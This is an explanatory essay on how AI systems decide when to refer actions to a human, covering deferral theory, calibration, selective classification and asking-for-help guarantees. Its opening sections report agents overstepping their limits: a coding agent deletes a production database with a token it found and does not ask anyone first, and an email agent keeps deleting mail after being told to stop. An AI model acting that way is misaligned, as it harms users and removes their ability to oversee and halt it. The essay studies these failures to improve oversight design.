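# When an AI system decides whether a human must be consulted

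## What it means for a system to decide when a person is consulted

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when something looks wrong. Checking every case by hand is slow and expensive, so many organisations let the system handle most cases alone and pass on only those that seem to need a person. An email assistant, for example, may file newsletters unprompted but ask before it deletes a contract. Passing a case to a person for decision is a *referral*, also called *deferral* or *escalation* in the literature. Referring only some cases saves a lot of labour, but it means the software decides which cases a person sees. If it fails to refer a case that needed a person, there is usually no record of the mistake.

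On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened. The agent (a language model that carries out a task by running commands itself) was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system where developers test changes before making them in production, the live system that customers use. When it hit a credential mismatch, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host, and that volume held the production database. To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS kept the token for managing web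 domains, but it also worked for everything else. The deletion took nine seconds, and no one was consulted at any point.

Crane then asked the agent for an explanation. In its reply, the agent admitted that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. The model generated this explanation after the fact, so it is not a record of what happened inside the model when it sent the command. But Railway's account matches it on the main point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody had told the agent to delete a database, and that it "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" toward fixing something unrelated. Railway later recovered the data.

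Some social media users blamed PocketOS for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane answered, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He also complained that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says it did, but that the steps for creating a token did not make clear which kind to pick. Tighter permissions would probably have prevented the loss, but they would not have made the agent ask a person before acting.

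### From input to action

The system receives an *input*, in this case a task, an error message and the files on a developer's machine. It then forms a *situation assessment*, its own judgement of what is happening and how risky or uncertain it is. A *trigger*, which may be a written rule or another model, uses that assessment to decide whether to consult a person. If the trigger fires, the system sends a referral to a person, who decides whether the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the system acts without consulting anyone.

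People easily confuse the assessment with the trigger, which causes a lot of misunderstanding. For example, the rule "ask before deleting anything in production" is a sensible trigger. If the system assesses that a volume belongs to staging, it can apply the rule correctly and not ask.

Numeric triggers have the same problem. Suppose the system gives each action a risk score between 0 and 1 and refers everything above 0.3 to a person. (The theory of deferral has a formal rule for this, which compares the model's chance of error with the person's.) Lowering the threshold to 0.2 adds cases that looked somewhat risky. It would still miss an action scored 0.01, which is roughly the score one would expect if the system were about to delete a live database that it had mistaken for a test copy.

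*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. In this framework people do all four, and software such as a warning system is an optional aid. A system that makes its own referrals takes over the monitoring, the risk assessment and half of the deciding. The person joins late, and only for the cases the system refers.

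### Four ways to start a review

In the simplest arrangement, a person must approve every action before it happens, so no assessment by the system can keep a case from a reviewer.

A person can also watch and intervene on their own initiative. This works if the person notices in time and has a working way to stop the machine, and neither is certain. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her real inbox in February 2026. The agent began deleting mail, and it carried on after Yue noticed and told it to stop. She could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

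A *fixed trigger* requires the system to consult a person for every action of a listed type, however it judges the particular case. Railway's own agent has one. According to Abdelwahab, it stages all destructive operations for the user to review before they take effect. The user would therefore review even a deletion that the agent considered trivial.

But a rule that exists only as text in a model's instructions is not a fixed trigger, because the model still has to retain it and recognise when it applies. Yue had told OpenClaw to suggest deletions and do nothing until she said so, but the instruction appears to have dropped out of the model's working memory as her mail filled it. PocketOS had a written rule against running destructive "git" commands (git is a tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user asked for them. A database deletion is not a git command, so only the agent could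 judge that the rule covered it. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

In the remaining arrangement, the system itself decides when to consult a person. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives an example from clinical trials. An AI system processes most reports of non-serious adverse events by itself and flags the ones it cannot handle, such as those with coding discrepancies or doubts about how serious the event was. A report that describes a serious event in bland language may raise no such doubt, in which case the system processes it without human review.

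Kandikatla and Radeljić classify this example as "human-on-the-loop", their term for a system that runs independently while people monitor it and intervene when needed. They contrast it with "human-in-the-loop", where people take an active part in the decisions, and "human-in-command", where people keep final authority. These labels are common in policy documents, but they do not specify who starts a review. "Human-on-the-loop" covers both an operator who watches a screen all day and one who waits for the system to raise a flag, which may never happen.

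An older scale does better on this point. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) is about remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and its ten levels of automation became the standard reference. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reproduces a summary of them. At level one, the computer offers no help and the human does everything. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level seven, it acts and then always informs the human. At level eight, it informs the human only if asked, and at level nine, only if it decides to. At level ten, it ignores the human altogether.

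When a person checks every action, the system is at level five. When people intervene on their own initiative, it is at level seven or eight, where the machine acts first and the person finds out afterwards. A fixed trigger keeps the listed actions at level five and allows higher levels for the others, and anyone who reads the list can tell which actions are which. When the system judges whether to consult someone, it in effect picks its own level for each case, five for the cases it refers and something like nine for the rest. Strictly, level nine concerns telling people afterwards, while a referral asks them beforehand, but the system has the same discretion over whether to involve them.

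Shneiderman objects that the scale has only one dimension, so more automation has to mean less human control, although a good design might offer plenty of both. He cites a refinement from 2000 that splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The split is useful here because a company can leave the choice of action to people and still automate the analysis that determines whether they are given a choice to make.

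### What a trigger can get right and wrong

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an observer gathers cues until the evidence warrants stepping in. A trigger does the same job and has the same four possible results. It can refer a case that needed a person (a hit) or a harmless one (a false alarm). It can let a harmless case through, which is the purpose of having a trigger. It can also let through a case that needed a person, so that nobody looks at it (a *silent miss*).

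A person reviews both hits and false alarms and gives a verdict, and anyone who later doubts the verdict can reopen the case. When the system handles a case without consulting anyone, the log entry is something like "handled automatically", whether the case was harmless or a silent miss. To tell the two apart, someone has to review cases that the system has already marked as not needing review.

"Silent" describes the moment of decision, but the consequences can be obvious. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, and the next morning car-rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. In other cases, such as a wrongly closed adverse-event report, people may never notice the mistake.

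Three measures describe how a trigger performs. *Recall* is the share of cases needing referral that the trigger catches, and one minus recall is the false-negative rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the trigger flags. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the system handles without a person. An operator can read coverage off the log, and can estimate the false-positive rate fairly well as long as harmful cases are rare. But the operator cannot calculate recall from the log, because its denominator includes the cases the trigger missed, and the log does not show how many there were.

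### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. The trigger sends 16 of the harmful actions and 184 harmless ones to reviewers, who stop half of the harmful actions they see. The reviewers stop 8 harmful actions and approve 8, and the other 4 go ahead without review. The trigger's recall is 80%, its false-positive rate is about 1.8% (184 of 9,980 harmless actions), and its coverage, the share of all actions not sent for review, is 98%.

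Suppose instead that the error that makes an action harmful also tends to make it look safe, so the trigger refers only 6 of the 20 harmful actions. The number of false alarms, 184, and the reviewers stay the same.

| | 16 referred | 6 referred |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by reviewers | 8 | 3 |
| Passed after review | 8 | 3 |
| Passed unseen | 4 | 14 |
| Harmful actions that go ahead | 12 | 17 |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |
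| Coverage | 98.0% | 98.1% |

The share of harmful actions that review stops is recall multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% in the left-hand column and 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% in the right. The trigger's recall therefore limits how many harmful actions reviewers can stop. Flawless reviewers in the right-hand column would stop 6, fewer than reviewers with a 50% catch rate stop in the left-hand column.

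To the operator, the agent even appears to have improved. Between the two columns, referrals fall from 200 to 190, coverage rises slightly, and reviewers stop 3 actions instead of 8. The log would look much the same if the trigger still had 80% recall and the agent had attempted only seven or eight harmful actions.

*Correlated errors* are errors with a common cause, so that a check tends to fail when the thing it checks fails. PocketOS looks like a clear case, if one accepts the agent's later text as a rough guide. The agent mistook the volume for a staging volume. That mistake led it to delete the volume, because deletion seemed a reasonable repair, and to do so without asking, because the repair seemed too minor to ask about. Crane remarks that "both safeguards failed simultaneously", meaning Cursor's built-in rules and his own project's rules. The same model had to read and apply both,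 so this is less of a coincidence than it sounds.

How strongly the errors are correlated depends on what does the judging. When the acting system assesses its own actions, the correlation is about as strong as it can be. A second model can weaken it. One example is an approval classifier, which allows or blocks an agent's proposed action in place of a human approver. But if the second model relies on the agent's description of its actions, or learned from similar data, it may well repeat the mistake.

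A sensor check compares a measured quantity with a limit or with another measurement, so its result does not depend on what the agent believes. The software equivalent is to look up a fact about the system. Crane complains that Railway's interface never asked for confirmation before deleting a volume "in use by a service". Looking up whether the volume was in use would have given the right answer however confused the agent was. But such a check covers only what somebody thought to measure.

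### Two ways a tested arrangement stops working

All of these figures apply only to a particular set of cases. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it was trained or tested on, and a trigger with 80% recall in testing may have much lower recall after such a shift. Yue's agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox, but the real inbox was far bigger, and its size apparently caused the agent to lose her instruction. Gaube and colleagues list signs of a mismatch between training and deployment among the cues that overseers need to see. A system that makes its own referrals would have to detect the mismatch itself, in the conditions where its judgement is least tested.

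People can also be wrong about whether a system will consult them. A *mode error* is acting on a wrong belief about which operating mode an automated system is in. Cursor markets its Plan Mode as limiting the agent to read-only operations until the user approves. Crane reports that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the software enforced this mode, after an agent had deleted files despite explicit instructions to halt. A user who believes the restriction is active has little reason to watch the screen, so they are unlikely to step in when the agent goes ahead without asking.

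## What the theory of deferral guarantees for single decisions

In 1957 C. K. Chow described a character-recognition machine that could decline to name a character and refer it to someone else. His paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the best possible rule for declining, now called Chow's rule, and relates the error rate to the share of cases that the machine declines.

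Suppose a wrong answer incurs a loss of 1, a right answer incurs no loss, and a referral incurs a fixed loss c. The machine's expected loss from answering is the chance that its best answer is wrong, so it should refer the case whenever that chance is above c. With c = 0.2 and a yes-or-no question, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and refers everything in between. The exact probability often doesn't matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96.

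No other rule has a lower average cost than Chow's. But his proof assumes that the machine knows the true probabilities, which are usually unknown in real problems, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on remote-sensing images. This helps if a model is overconfident about forests but not fields, but it can't help if the model is overconfident about only some forests.

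### Bringing in the expert's mistakes

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty c to every referral, as if the human were equally accurate on every case. *Learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, accounts for the human expert's errors. The system has a classifier and a *rejector*, a learned component that decides whether the classifier or the expert answers each case.

The standard formulation comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Write x for the input, y for the right answer and m for the expert's answer. The classifier's answer is h(x), and the rejector's output r(x) is 0 to keep the case and 1 to refer it. The loss to minimise is

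L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if not, and E is the average over all cases. This is just the error rate of the team. It counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it refers.

For any single input there are only two options, so the best rejector picks whichever has the lower chance of error. It refers the case when

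max P(y | x) ≤ P(m = y | x)

that is, when the expert's chance of being right is at least the model's highest class probability. The expert may have information that the model lacks (a doctor can examine the patient), so a referral can beat even a perfect classifier. The formula treats the expert's time as free, but one can add a charge for it.

The loss also adds 1 for every error, whether the system misfiles a newsletter or deletes a production database. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) list this equal weighting among the obstacles to practical use. They add that most methods ignore how many cases reviewers can handle, and that training usually requires every expert's answer to every training case. Their own system can weight errors differently and account for limited reviewer capacity. In tests on fraud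 detection with nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average.

Unequal costs are easy to put into the formula. If an error costs 100 times as much as a review, Chow's c becomes 0.01, and the system should refer a case when its chance of error reaches 1%. But then the system has to distinguish a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance, and a difference that small is hard to estimate. The theory also covers only separate decisions, so a sequence of actions, some of them irreversible, needs a different theory.

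### What a consistent loss promises

The team's error rate is hard to minimise directly, because it changes in jumps as the model changes. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's treats "refer" as one more class. If there are ten labels, the network has eleven outputs, which it converts into positive numbers q that add up to 1. The loss on each training case is

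−log q(y) − 1{m = y} · log q(refer)

The first term rewards the network for a high score on the right label. The second rewards a high score on "refer", but only if the expert got that case right.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the score of each label converges to P(y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)), and the score of "refer" to P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)). The denominators are the same, so choosing the highest score reproduces the optimal rule. A surrogate with this property is called *consistent*.

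Consistency matters in practice. Mozannar and Sontag trained a system on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using an extended version of the earlier loss from Madras and colleagues, which is not consistent. The rejector learned never to refer anything, because the classifier's loss kept falling towards zero during training while the expert's loss stayed constant, so a referral always looked like the worse choice.

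Consistency guarantees less than it seems to, because it concerns the best of all possible functions, and a real network can represent only some of them. Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that the guarantee may then be of little value. They cite a known result that, if even the best linear classifier makes some errors, training on a convex surrogate can produce one with an arbitrarily high error rate. They also prove a bound for limited data, but it compares the result with the best pair of classifier and rejector of the chosen type, which may itself be poor. The bound is also for a system that minimises the error count directly, which is the computation the surrogate was meant to avoid.

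In experiments, the method beat the obvious alternative, which is to train a classifier and a separate model of the expert, then refer the case if the expert model's confidence score is higher than the classifier's. With 2,000 training images, the method's accuracy was 70.12%, against 62.33% for the alternative. Another test used simulated annotators who made mistakes at the rates of real ones and were right 95.22% of the time. The method reached 96.29% accuracy and classified about 52% of the images itself. Judging by this coverage alone would have favored the alternative, which classified about 79% of the images itself but reached 95.09% accuracy, slightly less than the annotators would have managed alone.

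Later work found problems with the surrogate. Alves and colleagues report that Verma and Nalisnick found it gives miscalibrated estimates of the expert's chance of being right. Alves and colleagues also object to training the classifier and rejector together, because the classifier then neglects the cases meant for the expert and is worst at the ones it must handle when experts are unavailable. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) offers a new loss but leaves exact consistency for anything other than a plain count of errors to future work.

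### A case the rule gets wrong

These results concern true probabilities, but a deployed system has only its own estimates. Suppose a model outputs 97% confidence on a certain kind of input but is right on 60% of such inputs, while the expert would be right on 90%.

The rule would refer the case if it used the model's true accuracy of 0.60, which is below the expert's 0.90. It keeps the case because the model reports 0.97. Over 1,000 such inputs, this saves the expert 1,000 reviews, but the model makes 400 errors, compared with the 30 implied by its reported accuracy and the 100 the expert would have made.

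The error here comes from the system's reported confidence of 97%, since the rule is sound and the estimate of the expert's accuracy is exactly right. Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would also keep the case. Setting c below 0.03 would make the system refer these inputs, but also every other case with a reported confidence of 97%, including those where the figure is accurate.

*Calibration*, which means adjusting the scores until the model is right on 97% of the cases to which it gives 97%, does not solve this because it only constrains average accuracy. Suppose the model scores 1,000 cases at 0.97. It gets 940 of the 950 ordinary cases right, but only 30 of the 50 troublesome ones. That makes 970 out of 1,000, so the model is perfectly calibrated. It still decides all 50 troublesome cases without consulting a human, and they account for 20 of its 30 errors.

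Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that a model's highest class probability is an optimal score for deciding what to refer if it equals the chance of being right for each individual input. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on statistical tests. If a case needs referral whenever the model would get it wrong, the lemma implies that a trigger gets the highest possible recall for a given false-positive rate when its score compares how common an input is among the model's right answers with how common it is among its wrong ones. That ratio is also unknown, so Heng and Soh approximate it by measuring whether a new input is closer to training examples the model got right or to ones it got wrong. Their scores did better than existing ones on a range of image and language tests, but they depend on new mistakes resembling old ones.

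### The selective-classification gap

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines how far real models fall short of an ideal trigger. A selective classifier answers when its confidence score is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. The ideal version ranks every case it would get right above every case it would get wrong.

The *perfect-ordering bound* is the accuracy a model would have at each level of coverage, the share of cases it handles itself, if it referred the cases it would get wrong first. A model that is right on 90% of all cases could handle 90% of them without error if it referred the 10% it would get wrong. At 95% coverage it would have to make some errors, and its accuracy would be 0.90 / 0.95, or about 94.7%. The *selective-classification gap* is the difference between this bound and the real system's accuracy at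 the same coverage.

In the example of the 1,000 calibrated cases, an operator who has capacity for 30 reviews would ideally send the 30 errors to reviewers. But all 1,000 cases have the same score, so the choice among them is arbitrary, and the reviews would catch about one error. The trigger therefore has a recall of about 3%, even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms. *Bayes noise* is unavoidable for any model because the input does not fully determine the answer. *Approximation error* arises when the model is too simple for the task. *Ranking error* is the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong cases. It equals the model's average chance of being right on the cases it should have kept at that coverage, minus its average chance on the cases it did keep. *Statistical noise* comes from testing on a limited sample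 and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift. The terms interact, since a bigger model often ranks better too, so the sum works better as a checklist than as an exact account of where the errors came from.

Ranking error matters most for referral, because it measures the errors that a better trigger could have caught with the same model and the same number of reviews. The usual recalibration methods barely reduce it. Most are monotone, so they may turn 0.97 into 0.85 and 0.90 into 0.75, but they never change which of two cases scores higher. A system that refers the lowest-scoring tenth therefore refers the same tenth as before, and recalibration can't separate the 50 troublesome cases from the 950 ordinary ones. It does change the number of referrals when the threshold is fixed at, for example, 0.8,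 and it can change the outcome of a comparison with the expert.

Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, can occasionally reverse the order of two cases by confidence when there are three or more classes. The method divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number before converting them into probabilities. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two inputs have confidences of 0.576 and 0.512 before scaling, and 0.411 and 0.428 afterwards. They argue that such reversals require finely tuned scores and affect very few inputs.

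Their experiments support this. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling made three different networks better calibrated but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because the networks disagree about hard cases and the average reorders them. A short test of Gemma 3 on multiple-choice questions gave similar results, though the model had only 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The size of the gap depended heavily on the questions: summed over all levels of coverage, it was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of one test and 0.316 on the noisiest. The study did not cover free-form work, which is what agents do, partly because researchers have not agreed on how to turn a long generated text into a single confidence score.

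The paper also offers a way to detect ranking error, which is to train a small second network to predict where the main model will be wrong. If the second network predicts errors better than the main model's own confidence does, the confidence scores contain ranking error that could be corrected. The second network hardly improved on the confidence scores on CIFAR-10, but it improved on them a good deal on photographs of 196 types of car. However, it must be trained on cases with known answers, and an organisation that checks only the cases its system refers will not have answers for the rest.

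### When the cases change

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, note that most methods assume no distribution shift. The classical theory covers a model's failures on familiar inputs. A model can also fail on familiar things in an unfamiliar form, such as a scan from a new machine, or on inputs whose right answer is not among its labels, where any label it gives is wrong. An email assistant that sorts mail into newsletters, invoices and personal letters has no correct label for a court summons, but may still be very confident that it is an invoice. Liang and colleagues propose scores that work better in all of these situations, though they assume that an earlier step has removed outliers that follow no pattern.

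Rabanser and Papernot tested how the gap between a model's accuracy and the perfect-ordering bound changes when the test data differ from the training data. They used CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 types of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and noise, at increasing levels of severity, and Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset in which the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. The gap widened on both datasets, and on the damaged photographs it grew with the severity of the damage. The bound already takes overall accuracy into account, so the wider gap means that the models, which Rabanser and Papernot describe as "over-confidently wrong", also got worse at picking out the cases they were getting wrong.

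The Camelyon17 result is the more informative of the two because its shift occurred naturally. A hospital that buys a system tested elsewhere faces the same kind of shift. If it sets the threshold so that the system refers 10% of cases, as in the trial, the workload will be as planned, but those cases will include a smaller share of the system's errors than they did in the trial.

According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which reviews the known impossibility results, guaranteeing good referrals under any shift requires either assumptions about the shift or a system that is free to abstain on some inputs. Work on PQ learning, which began in 2020, shows that abstaining makes such a guarantee possible. A related approach rejects a whole batch of new data if it looks too different from the training data. The drawback is reduced coverage. If the new inputs are unlike anything in training,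 a system with such a guarantee may have to refer nearly all of them, leaving people to do the work that the organisation wanted to save.

### Misses that fall on one group

Averages can also hide that missed errors affect some groups more than others. Suppose a trigger catches 90% of the errors that affect a majority group and 40% of those that affect a minority group. If four fifths of the errors affect the majority, overall recall is 80%, which looks respectable.

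*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining on uncertain cases raised average accuracy on five image and text datasets but also widened the differences between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining cases fell as the model abstained more.

A small example shows how abstaining can lower a model's accuracy for a group. Suppose a model handles ten cases from the group. It gets four wrong with high confidence, because it relies on a cue that is misleading for this group, and six right with low confidence, so its accuracy is 60%. If it refers the three cases it is least sure of, it gives up three right answers. It keeps three right and four wrong, and its accuracy drops to 43%. The paper's remedy is to train models to be equally accurate across groups before they abstain. With such models, abstaining helped every group.

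Adding a fair reviewer does not necessarily make a system fairer. Mozannar and Sontag tested referral on about 25,000 tweets, in a task to detect hate speech and offensive language. They measured how much higher the false-positive rate was for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. The difference was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated fair expert. When the system referred cases to this expert by comparing confidence scores, the difference rose to 0.449. With another simulated expert, who made more mistakes on the other tweets, it fell to 0.151. The fairness of the combined system therefore depends on which cases get referred, and inspecting the model and the reviewer separately is not enough to determine it. These figures cover wrongful flags, not misses, but an organisation that wants to know its miss rates by group faces the same difficulty.

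### When the model's confidence is not enough

The errors discussed so far come from a model's poor estimates of its own accuracy. A system whose estimates are perfect can still refer the wrong cases if it ignores what the expert is good at.

A model might read a blurred scan correctly 55% of the time and a radiologist 50% of the time, while for a clear scan of a rare disease the figures are 80% and 99%. A trigger that uses only the model's confidence refers the blurred scan first, which slightly lowers the chance of a correct reading. It would be better to refer the scan of the rare disease, which the radiologist is much more likely than the model to read correctly.

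*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) works out when a model's confidence alone is enough to decide which cases to refer. The paper studies cascades, in which a cheap model passes some cases to an expensive one, but the same mathematics applies to a human expert. The best rule refers a case when the second decision-maker's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than the cost of asking. Confidence alone does equally well if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second decision-maker. This holds, for example, if the expert is equally reliable on every case. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is never wrong.

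They then demonstrated three conditions under which the confidence rule fails. The first is when the second model is a specialist. They paired a general image classifier with a model trained on all the training images of dogs and as few as 2% of the others. The confidence rule sent the specialist difficult images of all kinds, when it should have sent images of dogs. The second condition is label noise, where the rule wasted referrals on cases on which both models could only guess. The third is distribution shift. They trained both models on data with few examples of most classes and tested them on balanced data. The larger model did better on the rare classes, but the confidence rule didn't account for that.

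In all three settings, a small network trained to predict when the second model would do better made better referrals. But in one run the second model was also trained on 8% of the non-dog images, which made its strengths harder to predict, and the small network fitted its training data closely but did badly on new cases. Human experts are probably harder to predict than a model trained on dogs.

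### When the expert changes

An estimate of the expert can also go out of date. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients whom they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The optimal rule for such an expert looks the same as before, except that the expert's chance of being right now depends on the time t:

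max P(y | x) ≤ P_t(m_t = y | x)

The right-hand side is difficult to estimate. In training, the system has data on whether the expert was right in every case, but in use it can get this only for the cases it refers, and only if somebody later checks the expert's answers. Mou and colleagues built a network that takes the expert's most recent observed result as input and carries it forward until the next referral.

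They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over a session as it had for three real annotators. For the annotator with the steepest decline, the team's accuracy was 90.38% with ordinary learning to defer and 93.70% with the new method. The gains for the other two were 2.15 and 0.92 percentage points. Replaying the annotators' actual answers gave gains of similar size, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest could have been due to chance. The improvement was also clear on chest X-rays, but they had exaggerated the radiologists' fatigue in that test to make the differences between methods easier to see.

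Most of the gain came from knowing the expert's usual daily pattern. Without any results from the expert, the network lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from the pattern, but a system that refers few cases gets little feedback then. Suppose the model is right 85% of the time and the expert's accuracy drops to 80%, so the system stops referring cases. If the expert recovers to 95% after lunch, the system gets no new results that would show the change, and it keeps working alone, still estimating the expert's accuracy at 80%.

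Mou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the system occasionally refer a case just to gather feedback. Random referrals would also provide some evidence about the model's accuracy on cases it would otherwise have kept, which is also the reason for auditing a sample of those cases. They also warn that a system that judges the expert unreliable takes over more cases, which reduces oversight if the model is wrong. They recommend that experts remain able to override the system, but this doesn't help with cases the experts never see.

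## What can be proved about agents that ask for help

The theory of deferral treats every case separately and averages the errors. This suits an agent that takes thousands of actions in a row poorly, because one irreversible mistake can outweigh everything it did right. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees are also unsuitable, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. These algorithms essentially try every behaviour and keep what works, which would be dangerous in a surgical robot.

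In their model, an agent acts for T steps. At each step it observes its situation and either picks an action itself or queries a *mentor*, a supervisor who shows it what to do. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. "Catastrophe" here means any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The agent's chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

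μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

*Regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's. As T grows, a good agent's regret should fall to zero, and so should the share of steps on which it queries the mentor. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. In this model, the mentor always answers and never gets tired. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

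### Why asking rarely is not enough in general

Their first theorem shows that for any agent whose query rate falls to zero, there are environments in which the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it.

In the construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1. This range is divided into many small sections, and in each section one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly dangerous. The agent can't work out the safe action in one section from what it knows about the others, so it has to guess in any section where it has never asked for help.

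Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps and asks for help 1,000 times. It never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it guesses on about 900,000 steps and gets about half of them wrong. Each wrong action has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe on average, and at most a 1 in 20,000 chance. After 450,000 wrong actions, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

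This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how common such environments are. But it holds even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will meet, so better forecasting would not avoid it.

### When the agent can learn to stop asking

The positive theorem also requires the mentor's behaviour to be learnable. Roughly, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies simple enough that an ordinary algorithm could learn to predict the mentor if mistakes were harmless. Formally, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension together with a limit on how precisely an adversary can choose the situations. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers a class can reproduce. The construction with the sections violates this condition because the number of possible patterns grows without limit.

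The algorithm that achieves the result uses a standard learning method called Hedge, which gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor, and proposes an action. The agent then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that same action. If that situation is similar enough to the current one, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random on a small share of steps and uses those answers to update the weights.

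Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the loss from each one. As T grows, the number of mistakes rises slowly, but the agent becomes stricter about what counts as close, so the loss per mistake falls faster than the number of mistakes rises. The total loss therefore goes to zero. The limit on the number of mistakes depends on the random queries, so even in theory the agent can't rely only on its own judgment about when to ask.

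### Where the proofs use familiarity

The distance check works because of an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. Write x for the current situation, x′ for an earlier one, π for the mentor's policy, and ‖x − x′‖ for the distance between the situations. The assumption is that, for some constant L,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The left-hand side is the difference in safety between doing what the mentor would do now and copying what the mentor did in the earlier situation. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.002, copying the old answer raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points. Without an assumption like this, the task is impossible even with a learnable mentor, because any mistake could be fatal.

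Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) defend the assumption in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* with the example of X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a good encoding would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent needs the correct distance to the nearest earlier case, but it doesn't need to know the encoding or the value of L. The paper acknowledges that this is like requiring a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and building one remains an open problem.

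Suppose an agent has often asked about deleting staging volumes, and the mentor has always approved. It then meets a production volume that it mistakes for a staging volume, as the PocketOS agent apparently did. The true distance to the earlier cases is large, but the agent measures it as close to zero, so it deletes the volume without asking. The theorem's limit on how bad a mistake can be no longer applies. More experience wouldn't help, since each new approval of a staging deletion adds another case that seems to match. If the agent asks at random on 1% of steps, it has a 1% chance of asking about this one.

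The distance serves as the situation assessment and the cut-off as the trigger. The proofs assume the assessment is correct and show that a trigger can then be safe with few requests for help.

### Earning reward where errors are permanent

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe needn't accomplish much. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in environments where each action affects which situation comes next and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

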